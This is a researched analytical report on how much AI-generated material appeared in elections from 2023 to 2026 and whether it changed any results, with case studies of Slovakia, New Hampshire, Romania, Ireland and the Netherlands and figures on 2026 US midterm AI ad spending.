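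IPIE's 215 incidents were clustered. If they had been spread at random across the 50 countries, about 49 countries would have had at least one. Incidents were reported in 40, so ten countries had none and some of the others had many. The share of countries with an incident doesn't show this clustering, because a country with one fake song about a minister counts the same as a country with dozens of forged speeches.

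### AI's share of the falsehoods

To test Eric Schmidt's prediction that elections would be awash with AI fakes, one needs to know what else people were seeing.

The News Literacy Project, a US organisation that teaches people to check what they read, collected viral falsehoods about the presidential race. Its *Track the trends* reports a partial count, with AI found in 45 of 672 examples (7%). Most of those were fabricated pictures of Trump, Biden or Harris, such as Trump among Black voters or Harris in communist dress. The final tally, in its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, was 6% of 941 examples, or about 56. The most common tactic was to make a false claim without evidence, which accounted for 147 examples.

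Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same project as finding cheap fakes about seven times as common as AI-made content. If that ratio held to the end, cheap fakes made up around 400 of the 941. They also report that one Indian fact-checker had reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and that the ratio in Bangladesh was more than 20 to 1. These counts cover only what fact-checkers noticed and thought worth checking. Fact-checkers in 2024 had strong reason to check any deepfake they found, so this selection probably raised the AI share, if it had any effect.

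Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the best-known figure. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major election periods (Clegg, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, 2024). He listed eleven elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Britain. The figure counts ratings by Meta's outside fact-checking partners (Axios, *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, 2024), so it does not measure what share of posts was AI-made or how many people saw those posts.

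Clegg's figure is for AI content about politics as a share of all fact-checked misinformation, which, read literally, includes fake cures and celebrity hoaxes. If only a fifth of that misinformation was political, AI's share of the political part could have been as high as 5%. That is close to the News Literacy Project's 6%, so the two figures may describe much the same situation. Meta gave the percentage without the totals behind it, and it had an interest in the answer because it runs the platforms and offers its own image generator. Still, the figure would have to be too low by a very large factor for the platforms to have been awash in AI-generated political content.

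Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, used AI models instead of fact-checkers to identify AI-generated material. They collected 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images about the US election from X, formerly Twitter, between July and September 2024. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each image was AI-generated. For the text, they trained a smaller model on tweets from the 2020 election and chatbot imitations of them. The models flagged about 12.3% of the images, or roughly 275,000, and 1.4% of the posts as AI-generated.

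When AI-generated material is rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.96 in testing. This score combines the share of AI items a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect. The test sets were half AI and half human, so if the detectors erred equally often on both, each wrongly flagged about 4% of the human material. The image detector flagged 12.3% of images. If *p* is the true share, then 0.96*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.123, which gives a *p* of about 9%. At the same error rate, the text detector would have flagged 4% of posts even if people had written all of them, but it flagged only 1.4%. It evidently behaved differently on real posts than in testing, so the 1.4% could be mostly false alarms or could miss many AI-written posts.

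Nine per cent of images is still far more than Meta's 1%, but the gap is smaller than it seems because Chen and colleagues counted every AI picture, including jokes, decorations and flattering portraits, and did not assess whether any misled people. AI pictures were common on X in the summer of 2024, but debunked ones were uncommon. About 10% of the accounts that shared AI images posted 80% of them. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of images from the same campaign, found that the meme format raised engagement while AI content lowered it.

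### Requests that the image generators refused

AI companies instead reported how many image requests they refused. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before election day. Clegg reported that Meta's generator refused 590,000 requests for images of the same people in that month. Together, the two tools refused about 28,000 requests a day.

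The companies counted every refused request for a politician's image, whatever its purpose, so the total does not mean that 840,000 deepfakes were prevented. A request for Trump as a garden gnome counted the same as one for Trump in handcuffs. Someone who rephrased a prompt ten times may have added ten to the total, and someone who gave up could have used another tool. The refusals do show that people requested far more pictures of candidates than the few dozen fakes in the News Literacy Project's collection. They did not cover misleading images without a politician in them. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that Meta's tool readily produced images that fitted the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets, as Tuquero reports.

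### How many people remembered seeing one

In a Turing Institute survey in Britain, about 6% of respondents recalled seeing a political deepfake, while more than 90% worried that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate opinion, according to UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn’t*. Another study found that only one Briton in 20 recognised any of the most widely shared political deepfakes, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), which cites the Financial Times. Even 5% or 6% is around three million adults, if the samples were representative.

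People's memories are a poor measure of how much AI-generated material appeared, because someone completely fooled by a deepfake will not report having seen one. People can also overcount, since social media users were more likely to mistake a real photograph for an AI image than the reverse, according to PetaPixel.

An American survey cited by Gilbert + Tobin gives a very different picture: 48% of respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their decision about whom to vote for. People can hardly feel influenced by something they never came across, so either exposure was many times higher in the United States than in Britain or respondents were answering a looser question. The US campaign did have more deepfakes, and the news covered them heavily. But a year of hearing that deepfakes were everywhere could also explain the 48%, so I would not take it as a measure of how many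 there were.

### Why the same number reassures one reader and alarms another

IPIE's scientists found their 215 incidents alarming. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, said that harmful misuse had largely eclipsed the technology's potential benefits, and a colleague called generative AI "a present force", according to IPIE. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, took the same total as good news. Its *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports "just 215 instances", far fewer than expected. It also wrongly calls all 215 deepfake disinformation. IPIE counted every reported political use of generative AI and did not classify 31% of them as harmful.

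The count of 215 is very small compared with the flood that people had predicted, and *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), written for the Munich Security Conference, judged AI disinformation "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". But a spread to 40 countries in two years is fast, given that there was almost none before ChatGPT. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, a foundation that supports election authorities, warns against relaxing on the strength of the early evidence. Both assessments can be right, because AI had spread to most places that voted, but little of it was reported in most of them.

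Counts of AI-generated election material include only the cases that someone reported. For its *AI/Democracy Initiative*, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) searched newspaper coverage in six countries and found the most articles and incidents in the United States and the fewest in South Africa. Americans may have used AI more, but the United States could also have come first because more reporters there write about AI. DGAP's researchers warn that their method misses small cases and those that stay on social media, and that campaigns have little reason to admit using AI. Staff at the news site Rest of World, which ran its own tracker, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that Western outlets paid less attention to elections in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The Abundance Institute, which tracked AI in the US campaign, looked for stories that several websites had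 run under similar headlines, so it would have missed a fake that only one local paper covered.

AI-generated material in private messages is even harder to measure, because trackers cannot read private WhatsApp groups. Clegg describes a tipline in India, run by Meta and a coalition of fact-checkers, to which WhatsApp users could send suspicious audio or video, but it could assess only what somebody already doubted. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reports the Turing Institute's call for a rule that platforms give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns, which would help more with public posts than with private ones.

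The News Literacy Project's staff would have had to miss six AI fakes for every one they found, and no cheap fakes at all, for AI material to have equalled cheap fakes in their collection. That seems unlikely for pictures and video, which often still looked artificial in 2024, but quite possible for text. A false post that a chatbot wrote looks just like one that a person typed, so any of those 147 bare assertions could have been AI-generated.

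## Did AI-generated fakes disrupt or decide any election?

Although the counts of fakes were low, a single fake could have disrupted an election by changing the winner or by halting or delaying the vote. Commentators have said that one did so in Slovakia in 2023, but nobody can show that it moved enough votes to change the result. The New Hampshire primary of January 2024 became the standard warning of the danger, though the fake there reached too few voters to change the winner. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court mentioned artificial intelligence when it annulled a presidential election. The annulment did disrupt the election, but nobody has shown that generative AI caused it.

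### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording began to spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a prominent journalist. The sound was so poor that the clip came with subtitles. A few days earlier, another fake had portrayed Šimečka as planning to double the price of beer, according to The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023).

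*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the vote-rigging clip spread. At 12:05 on 28 September, Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where about 13,000 users viewed it. He forwarded it from a hidden account, so the clip could not be traced further back. At around 15:00 Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it drew about 50,000 views. The police warned the public within about an hour. Shortly before 22:00, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a debunking, which put the total at more than 100,000 views. The Slovak media regulator alerted the platforms, which blocked or deleted the clip, but it stayed up on Telegram.

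Nobody has identified who made the clip. On the day it appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the election in Šimečka's favour. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's unit for such threats saw similarities between the clip and the accusation but could not prove a connection.

Robert Fico, a populist who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia by about 23% to 18%, although exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that a digitally altered video had "swung" the vote. The exit polls are poor evidence for that claim. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so if the recording had turned a voter against Šimečka on Thursday, the change would have appeared in both Saturday's exit poll and the count. The gap between the two more likely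 came from Fico supporters who distrusted pollsters and refused to answer, as De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype*.

The size of the margin also counts against the claim. About three million people voted, so five points is roughly 150,000 votes. If the recording produced that margin by moving people directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's, about 75,000 voters would have had to switch, or three for every four views AFP counted. A Slovak analyst told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard the clip. Even with 300,000 listeners, a quarter would have had to switch, and some listeners probably backed Fico already, since the clip also circulated in Telegram channels that usually carried content supporting his party.

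A smaller effect could still have mattered for a smaller party. The Slovak National Party, whose seats gave Fico's coalition its majority, cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. Veronika Hincová Frankovská, who runs a Slovak fact-checking project, suspected that the clips had brought opponents of Progressive Slovakia out to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, makes the same argument at length but describes its analysis as speculative. Progressive Slovakia's vice-president told The Times that the party's own analysis suggested it had done better among undecided voters in the final days, though the party also had reasons not to want to look beaten by a hoax.

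De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory without the recording. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and support for Ukraine was falling. They call the idea of a first election "swung by deepfakes" reductive. But voters who already expect fraud are also the most likely to believe a recording about it, and the two researchers themselves say it is hard to imagine more fertile ground. They list unknowns, including how far the clip travelled in private messages and how much it gained from politicians who shared it. Their essay supports the claim that there is no evidence the fake decided the election, but not the stronger claim that it had no effect.

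### New Hampshire, January 2024

The facts are much clearer in New Hampshire, where the man responsible, political consultant Steve Kramer, confessed. He wrote a script in which Joe Biden asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and skip the state's presidential primary. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, Kramer emailed the script to a New Orleans magician at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January and had a recording in a cloned Biden voice by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

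The next evening, two days before the vote, a calling company dialled 9,581 numbers from Kramer's list of likely Democratic voters. The caller ID Kramer had chosen was the number of an organiser of the campaign to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot. In a March 2025 ruling in a civil suit, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire put the total at about 10,000 calls "and perhaps significantly more".

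Authorities responded quickly, but the penalties have mostly not taken effect. The FCC confirmed within weeks that its limits on artificial voices in telephone calls cover AI clones, and in September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The jury acquitted him on every count. A federal judge later ordered him to pay three voters $22,500, according to the Associated Press. Kramer has said he will not pay the voters or the FCC fine.

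New Hampshire's secretary of state had predicted 88,000 Democratic ballots, and voters cast 121,152, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024). The higher turnout doesn't prove that the calls failed, because the prediction was more than 33,000 ballots too low, over three times the number of calls. With an error that large, the calls could have kept several thousand people at home without anyone noticing.

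The number of calls is better evidence. If each of the 9,581 calls had kept one voter at home, turnout would have been about 130,700 without them, so the calls could have reduced the vote by at most about 7%. Biden won as a write-in by more than 50,000 votes, and Steinhauser (2024) noted in *On the trail* that no delegates were at stake. Unless the true number of calls was several times higher, this margin is evidence that the fake did not change the winner. The calls may still have stopped a few hundred people from voting. US states record who voted (though not how), so researchers could investigate this by comparing turnout among the people on Kramer's list with turnout among similar Democrats whom nobody called.

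### Romania, December 2024

Romania's constitutional court unanimously annulled an entire national election on 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian ultranationalist running as an independent, had won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. Bianca Selejan-Gutan writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) that polls had given him negligible support and that he had taken part in no televised debates. The court ordered a recount, found no fraud and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign, and the annulment followed two days later.

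The notes concerned promotion on TikTok. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reports that they described more than 25,000 accounts working for Georgescu and $381,000 in payments for promotion, while his support rose from 5% to 23% in three weeks. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes Telegram channels that helped Georgescu reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok. That is more than 70 views for each of Romania's about 19 million people, though some of the viewers may have been abroad or automated. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, described an effort to manipulate TikTok's algorithm with the help of influencers.

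None of these techniques requires generative AI. Influencers are people, and a coordinated account can paste a comment that a person wrote. The Romanian court did object to one candidate's "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), but it gave no example of an AI-made video, image or text. The phrase may refer to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is AI in a broad sense but ranks videos instead of creating them. The court objected more specifically that Georgescu's campaign material lacked the labels election law requires and that he had declared no spending. Someone in the network may well have used a chatbot to write comments, but that alone would not show that AI disrupted or decided the election.

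It isn't clear who organised the campaign, either. The notes strongly suggested a Russian role without directly alleging one, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an investigative outlet had traced money for part of the TikTok campaign to a centrist party, which may have wanted to take votes from a different far-right candidate. VSquare reports that prosecutors later charged one alleged sponsor with 265 counts of voter bribery, and charged Georgescu with six offences, none connected with the TikTok campaign.

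Even the effect of the TikTok promotion is uncertain, since nobody knows how many of Georgescu's two million voters would have backed him without it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote in its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* that judges who annul an election should state precisely which violations occurred and on what evidence, and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint in 2025 without examining the evidence, because the right he invoked covers elections to a legislature, not to Romania's presidency.

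### The United States, autumn 2024

Several of the best-known fakes that US officials attributed to Russia during the presidential campaign used actors. In September 2024 ODNI blamed Russian operatives for staging a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. A video that circulated on 24 October appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials identified it as a fake the same day, and ODNI, the FBI and CISA attributed it to Russian influence operatives the next day. On 1 November the three agencies also blamed Russian influence operatives for a video of men who claimed to be Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia.

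These are cheap fakes by the definitions used here. The ballot video required only a performer, a room and some printed envelopes, and an AI version would have had no obvious advantage.

The agencies described what Russia had made and why, but did not estimate how many votes it moved. The lack of an estimate is not evidence either way, because US intelligence agencies have long said that they assess what foreign powers do and do not analyse American public opinion. Officials did report one small disruption of the vote itself, though causing it required only an email account. On election day, polling places in Georgia closed briefly because of emailed bomb threats, many of which appeared to come from Russian email domains, according to the FBI.

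### India, Taiwan and Indonesia

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. Interviewees in both places included "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and those in India also included influencers and political consultants who made AI-generated material. Defenders in both places had expected AI to produce mostly deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw few of these compared with other uses of AI, including some that weren't meant to deceive. The paper sorts portrayals of candidates by whether the maker hides the use of AI and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks.

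| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": Narendra Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| Attacking | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fake": a speech altered to add a controversial remark |

Creators in India often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. One consultant told the researchers that he gave his images a cartoonish look because people who agreed with the message did not care whether the picture was real. Obvious fakes also carried less legal risk and were less likely to damage an influencer's reputation. These risks restrain identifiable people with clients but do little to restrain an anonymous account or a foreign government. Daepp and colleagues also doubt that the technical limits other researchers emphasise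 would stop a well-funded group.

They were more worried about what they call AIPasta, which is using AI to reword one message many times so that it looks like the opinion of many people. After Taiwan's government mistranslated a satellite alert as a missile warning, a flood of AI-reworded posts appeared. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such floods to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing opposed, still won the election.

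The interviews were mostly with experts and professionals, not voters, and included no creators in Taiwan. They provide good evidence of how and why people used AI, but they can't show whether that use changed any votes.

The best-known examples from Indonesia's February 2024 election belong in the table's row for flattering content, though Daepp and colleagues did no fieldwork there. Prabowo Subianto, a former general with a grim human-rights record, campaigned as a chubby AI-drawn cartoon. A politician from an allied party posted an AI video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, asking people to vote. Prabowo won by more than 30 points. The outgoing president was very popular and his son was Prabowo's running mate, so it would be hard to tell how much the cartoon added.

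### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Nobody can rerun an election without the fake, so researchers usually compare people who saw it with people who did not. But in most elections, few people saw any one fake. If 3% of voters saw a fake and it changed the votes of 2% of them, the national result would move by 0.06 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points, could not detect that.

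Running a survey large enough to find that effect is almost impossible. In a two-way race, the usual statistical test needs about 5,000 people who saw the fake to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift. If only 3% of voters saw it, pollsters would have to question roughly 170,000 people. Even then, comparing those who saw it with other voters might mislead, because people who see a fake about a politician tend to dislike that politician already. Tódová told The Times that her friends and readers recognised the Slovak recording as a deepfake, while supporters of Fico's party believed it. A survey would find that people who heard it voted heavily for Fico, but most of them would have done so anyway.

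Most of the studies show only that there is no evidence of an effect, which is much weaker than showing that the fakes had none. The Alan Turing Institute's researchers concluded after the US election that there was no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result, mainly because there was too little data on how such content affects voters. Łabuz and Nehring (2026), in *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, examined deepfakes reported in 11 countries in 2023, including Slovakia, Taiwan, India and Indonesia. They found no decisive influence on any result and assumed a minor one in two countries. They looked only for a direct and decisive influence because, they wrote, no adequate method exists for measuring the impact of deepfakes on a result.

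Exposure data come closer to showing that fakes had no effect, because a fake can hardly influence someone who neither sees it nor hears about it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached small audiences and came from accounts with few followers, which makes a large total effect from those public posts unlikely. But the rare, highly realistic fabrications drew more engagement than most other political deepfakes, so the small audience for most fakes doesn't rule out an effect from one of these. The conclusion about New Hampshire is the firmest only because investigators could count the calls and officials could count the ballots.

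### Denials, sexual fakes and trust

Researchers have measured some of the less dramatic harms better, mostly in experiments. One is the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a true story as fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI. Nobody measured how many voters believed him, but *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but it largely failed when there was video. Such denials may work better against video now that convincing deepfakes are common.

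De Nadal and Jančárik point out that politicians can also present a fake as genuine. Harabin and Marček spread the Slovak recording this way, and it was still on Marček's profile more than a month after Facebook marked it as false.

Sexual fakes have had the most concrete effect on a candidate. Muharrem İnce, who was polling at around 5%, quit Türkiye's presidential race in May 2023, days before the vote, after the circulation of sexual footage of him that he said was a deepfake. His withdrawal took a choice away from voters, and Łabuz and Nehring regard a forced withdrawal as different in kind from the other cases they studied. It probably didn't decide the presidency, since the two leading candidates went to a runoff, which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won.

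Women are the usual targets of sexual deepfakes. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, searched deepfake pornography sites in 2024 and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual fakes depicting 26 members of Congress. Of these members, 25 were women, about one in six of the women in Congress. The search counted mentions rather than images, and did not measure how many women left politics, or never entered it, because of such material. Daepp and colleagues suggest that one reason sexual fakes multiplied while political ones stayed limited is that people who make sexual fakes usually have no public reputation to protect and often face little risk of prosecution.

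Loss of trust is the hardest of these harms to attribute to AI. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than fooled, and the uncertain participants trusted news on social media less. In Slovakia, Kőváry Sólymos reported, a survey found that up to 54% of voters feared election fraud. But distrust there had been high long before the recording appeared, and several parties had campaigned on the danger of a rigged vote. A survey taken once, in one country, can't separate the effect of the fake recording from the effect of the politicians' claims.

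Warnings about deepfakes can themselves reduce trust. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings did not help participants spot fake political videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. Łabuz and Nehring fear that talk of an "information apocalypse" could do the same on a larger scale by persuading people that they can no longer believe anything they see.

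## Why did the worst election forecasts fail, and did the reasons still hold in 2026?

The forecasts that failed most clearly in 2024 were that AI fakes would swamp the campaigns and that they would decide or disrupt the vote. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have offered five main explanations. All five could be partly true, but they imply different outcomes once the tools improve. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, the tools had improved a great deal.

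| Explanation | Why little happened in 2024 | What better tools should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Making a fake was never the hard part. Getting people to see it was | More fakes but few extra viewers, unless somebody pays for an audience |
| Weak persuasion | One message rarely changes a vote | More and better fakes, with hardly any votes moved |
| Cheap fakes | Editing, relabelling and hired actors already did the job | AI replaces older tricks, and the amount of deception stays about the same |
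| Immature tools | The output looked artificial and campaigns were wary of it | A steep rise in use, and perhaps in effect |
| Precautions | Laws, platform rules, refusals and prepared officials held the fakes back | Trouble wherever the precautions lapse |

### Finding an audience

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2023 that the hard part of disinformation is getting people to see it, and research from before ChatGPT supports them. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) matched about 16,000 Twitter accounts to American voters and found that 1% of those voters accounted for 80% of the exposures to fake-news sites. Most of the others rarely saw such material, and producing ten times as much would not in itself put it in front of them.

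The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that voters in a campaign already have far more messages than they can take in, so any new one is "another drop in the ocean". It makes an exception for subjects on which little information circulates, where a fake has less competition. This describes a county election or a rumour about one polling station much better than a presidential race. Fact-checkers and trackers are also least likely to watch these local contests.

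In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian influence operation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles in their names. They placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world before OpenAI stopped them.

In 2020 the Russian operatives behind a website called Peace Data used AI only for the profile photographs of invented editors, and recruited real freelance journalists to write the articles. By 2026 AI could write the articles too, and a researcher at Clemson University said the Iranians' copy "looked and felt and read authentic". But the Iranians still got real outlets to publish it, because they needed those outlets' readers.

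This explanation applies mainly to anonymous accounts, foreign agencies and others without an audience. Parties can buy airtime and presidents have millions of followers, so they could already reach voters. Most parties and presidents did not use AI to deceive in 2024.

### Changing a vote

The best-known evidence on mass persuasion is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018). The two political scientists pooled 40 field experiments that compared randomly chosen voters whom campaigns had contacted by mail, advertising, phone or door-knocking with voters who were not contacted. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Their own nine new experiments gave similar results.

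Advertisements have slightly larger effects when researchers measure them straight away. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, in which the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Simon and Altay's 2025 review relies on this kind of evidence. If a professional campaign with a large budget can barely move voters, an AI-made message should struggle too, because voters have the same party loyalties.

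That argument has limits, because these experiments tested ordinary campaign messages. Advertisements mostly repeat what voters have already heard, but a faked confession would be news to them, and nobody can ethically test one in a real election. Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasion works better in ballot-measure campaigns and primaries, where party labels give voters less guidance, and the New Hampshire robocall went out before a primary.

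Besides, some fakes don't need to change anyone's political views. A false message that a polling station has moved can keep a voter at home.

### The false alarm of 2020

Deepfakes had prompted similar warnings before the 2020 US election. In June 2019 Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, urged social media companies to act before deepfakes had "polluted the 2020 elections". Texas made it a crime that year to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election, California passed a similar law with a 60-day window, and Facebook banned misleading deepfakes in January 2020. NPR reported at the time that deepfakes were mostly absent from the campaign.

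In 2018, a group of researchers made a much better forecast than any of these, in the form of a bet that specified an event, a threshold and a date. IEEE Spectrum reported that they bet cocktails on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anybody debunked it. The people who bet against it won.

Cheap fakes and immature tools are both good explanations for why deepfakes played little part in the 2020 election. A convincing face swap then took technical skill, many pictures of the target and long hours on a powerful computer, while anybody could slow down a clip of Nancy Pelosi. Precautions are a weaker explanation, because hardly anyone seems to have tried anything the new rules would have stopped.

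By 2024 cost was barely an obstacle to making AI fakes, as the $1 recording of Joe Biden's voice showed. Yet in one American collection, cheap fakes, which are made without AI, outnumbered AI-made ones by about seven to one. Price and difficulty therefore can't fully explain why AI fakes weren't more common. Poor quality may explain more. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) reports that Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI for PolitiFact, said AI content in 2024 generally did not look real enough. That would explain the shortage of convincing fake video better than the shortage of convincing fake audio, because AI audio was already good.

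The flood of deepfakes predicted for 2018 and 2020 did not come, so forecasters in 2023 should have lowered their odds of one in 2024. They should not have lowered them to zero, because cloning a voice in 2024 was much easier than swapping a face in 2020.

### What would show that precautions worked?

Before the 2024 vote, sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring disclaimers, and the federal Election Assistance Commission gave local officials an "AI toolkit", as Tuquero reported. These measures added to the ban on AI voices in unsolicited calls, the Munich accord and the chatbots' refusals. The predicted flood of AI disinformation did not arrive, but that doesn't show that the measures prevented it, since perhaps nobody was planning one.

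OpenAI and Meta could help settle the question by publishing what people did after a refusal. But in 2024 anyone with a good graphics card could avoid refusals by running an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion at home, and a foreign intelligence service certainly could. Refusals may have stopped many idle or impulsive fakes, but they are a poor explanation for why determined people made so few.

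Researchers could also compare states that had laws with states that had none. This would be hard for 2024 because the News Literacy Project's national collection of viral falsehoods contained only about 56 AI examples, and posts on X cross state lines. Texas offers a better test because its ban covers only the 30 days before an election. If the law deters people, deceptive AI videos should become less common in Texas about a month before each election, but not in states without a 30-day window.

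The most informative test of whether precautions limited the harm is to remove them and see what follows, and the United States has removed some of them. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February of that year, and the government stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared reports of threats. In October 2024, when the task force still existed, federal agencies took only a day to attribute the fake video of torn-up ballots in Pennsylvania to Russia.

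By contrast, at least 29 states have laws on AI in campaign advertising, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. There was still no federal rule in 2026, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and the courts had hardly tested the state laws.

### Ireland and the Netherlands, October 2025

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook. It imitated the state broadcaster RTÉ, using AI versions of its journalists, and reported that the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from the race. The claim was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, too late for officials to take his name off the ballot.

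Connolly denounced the video the same day, and Meta removed it. She won with 63% of first preferences, almost half a million votes ahead of Heather Humphreys.

This was almost exactly the kind of fake people had feared in 2023. It was realistic, came at the last minute, and was aimed at turnout. It did not change the winner, but the lead was too large for any fake of this kind to do so. The quick response may have helped, though we can't tell from this case how much. A race within two points might have gone differently.

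In the Dutch general election of 29 October, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom turned out to be running a Facebook page with AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance, including one of him under arrest. Wilders apologised. Timmermans's alliance fell from 25 seats to 20 and he resigned as leader, but no study has separated the effect of the images from other possible causes.

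An image of an arrest that never happened didn't need to be very realistic to please people who already wanted to see it. Ten years earlier somebody would have made it in Photoshop, so AI mostly saved the two politicians time.

### The US midterms of 2026

American campaigns quickly overcame their reluctance. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. For 2026, it had found $137 million spent on 220 videos by 11 October, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The final total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures are from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*,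 which relays a report by Poynter, a journalism institute.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains how the project's staff counted AI ads. They followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for artificial-looking pictures in the ads they already tracked. They took spending estimates for each ad from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm.

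| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |

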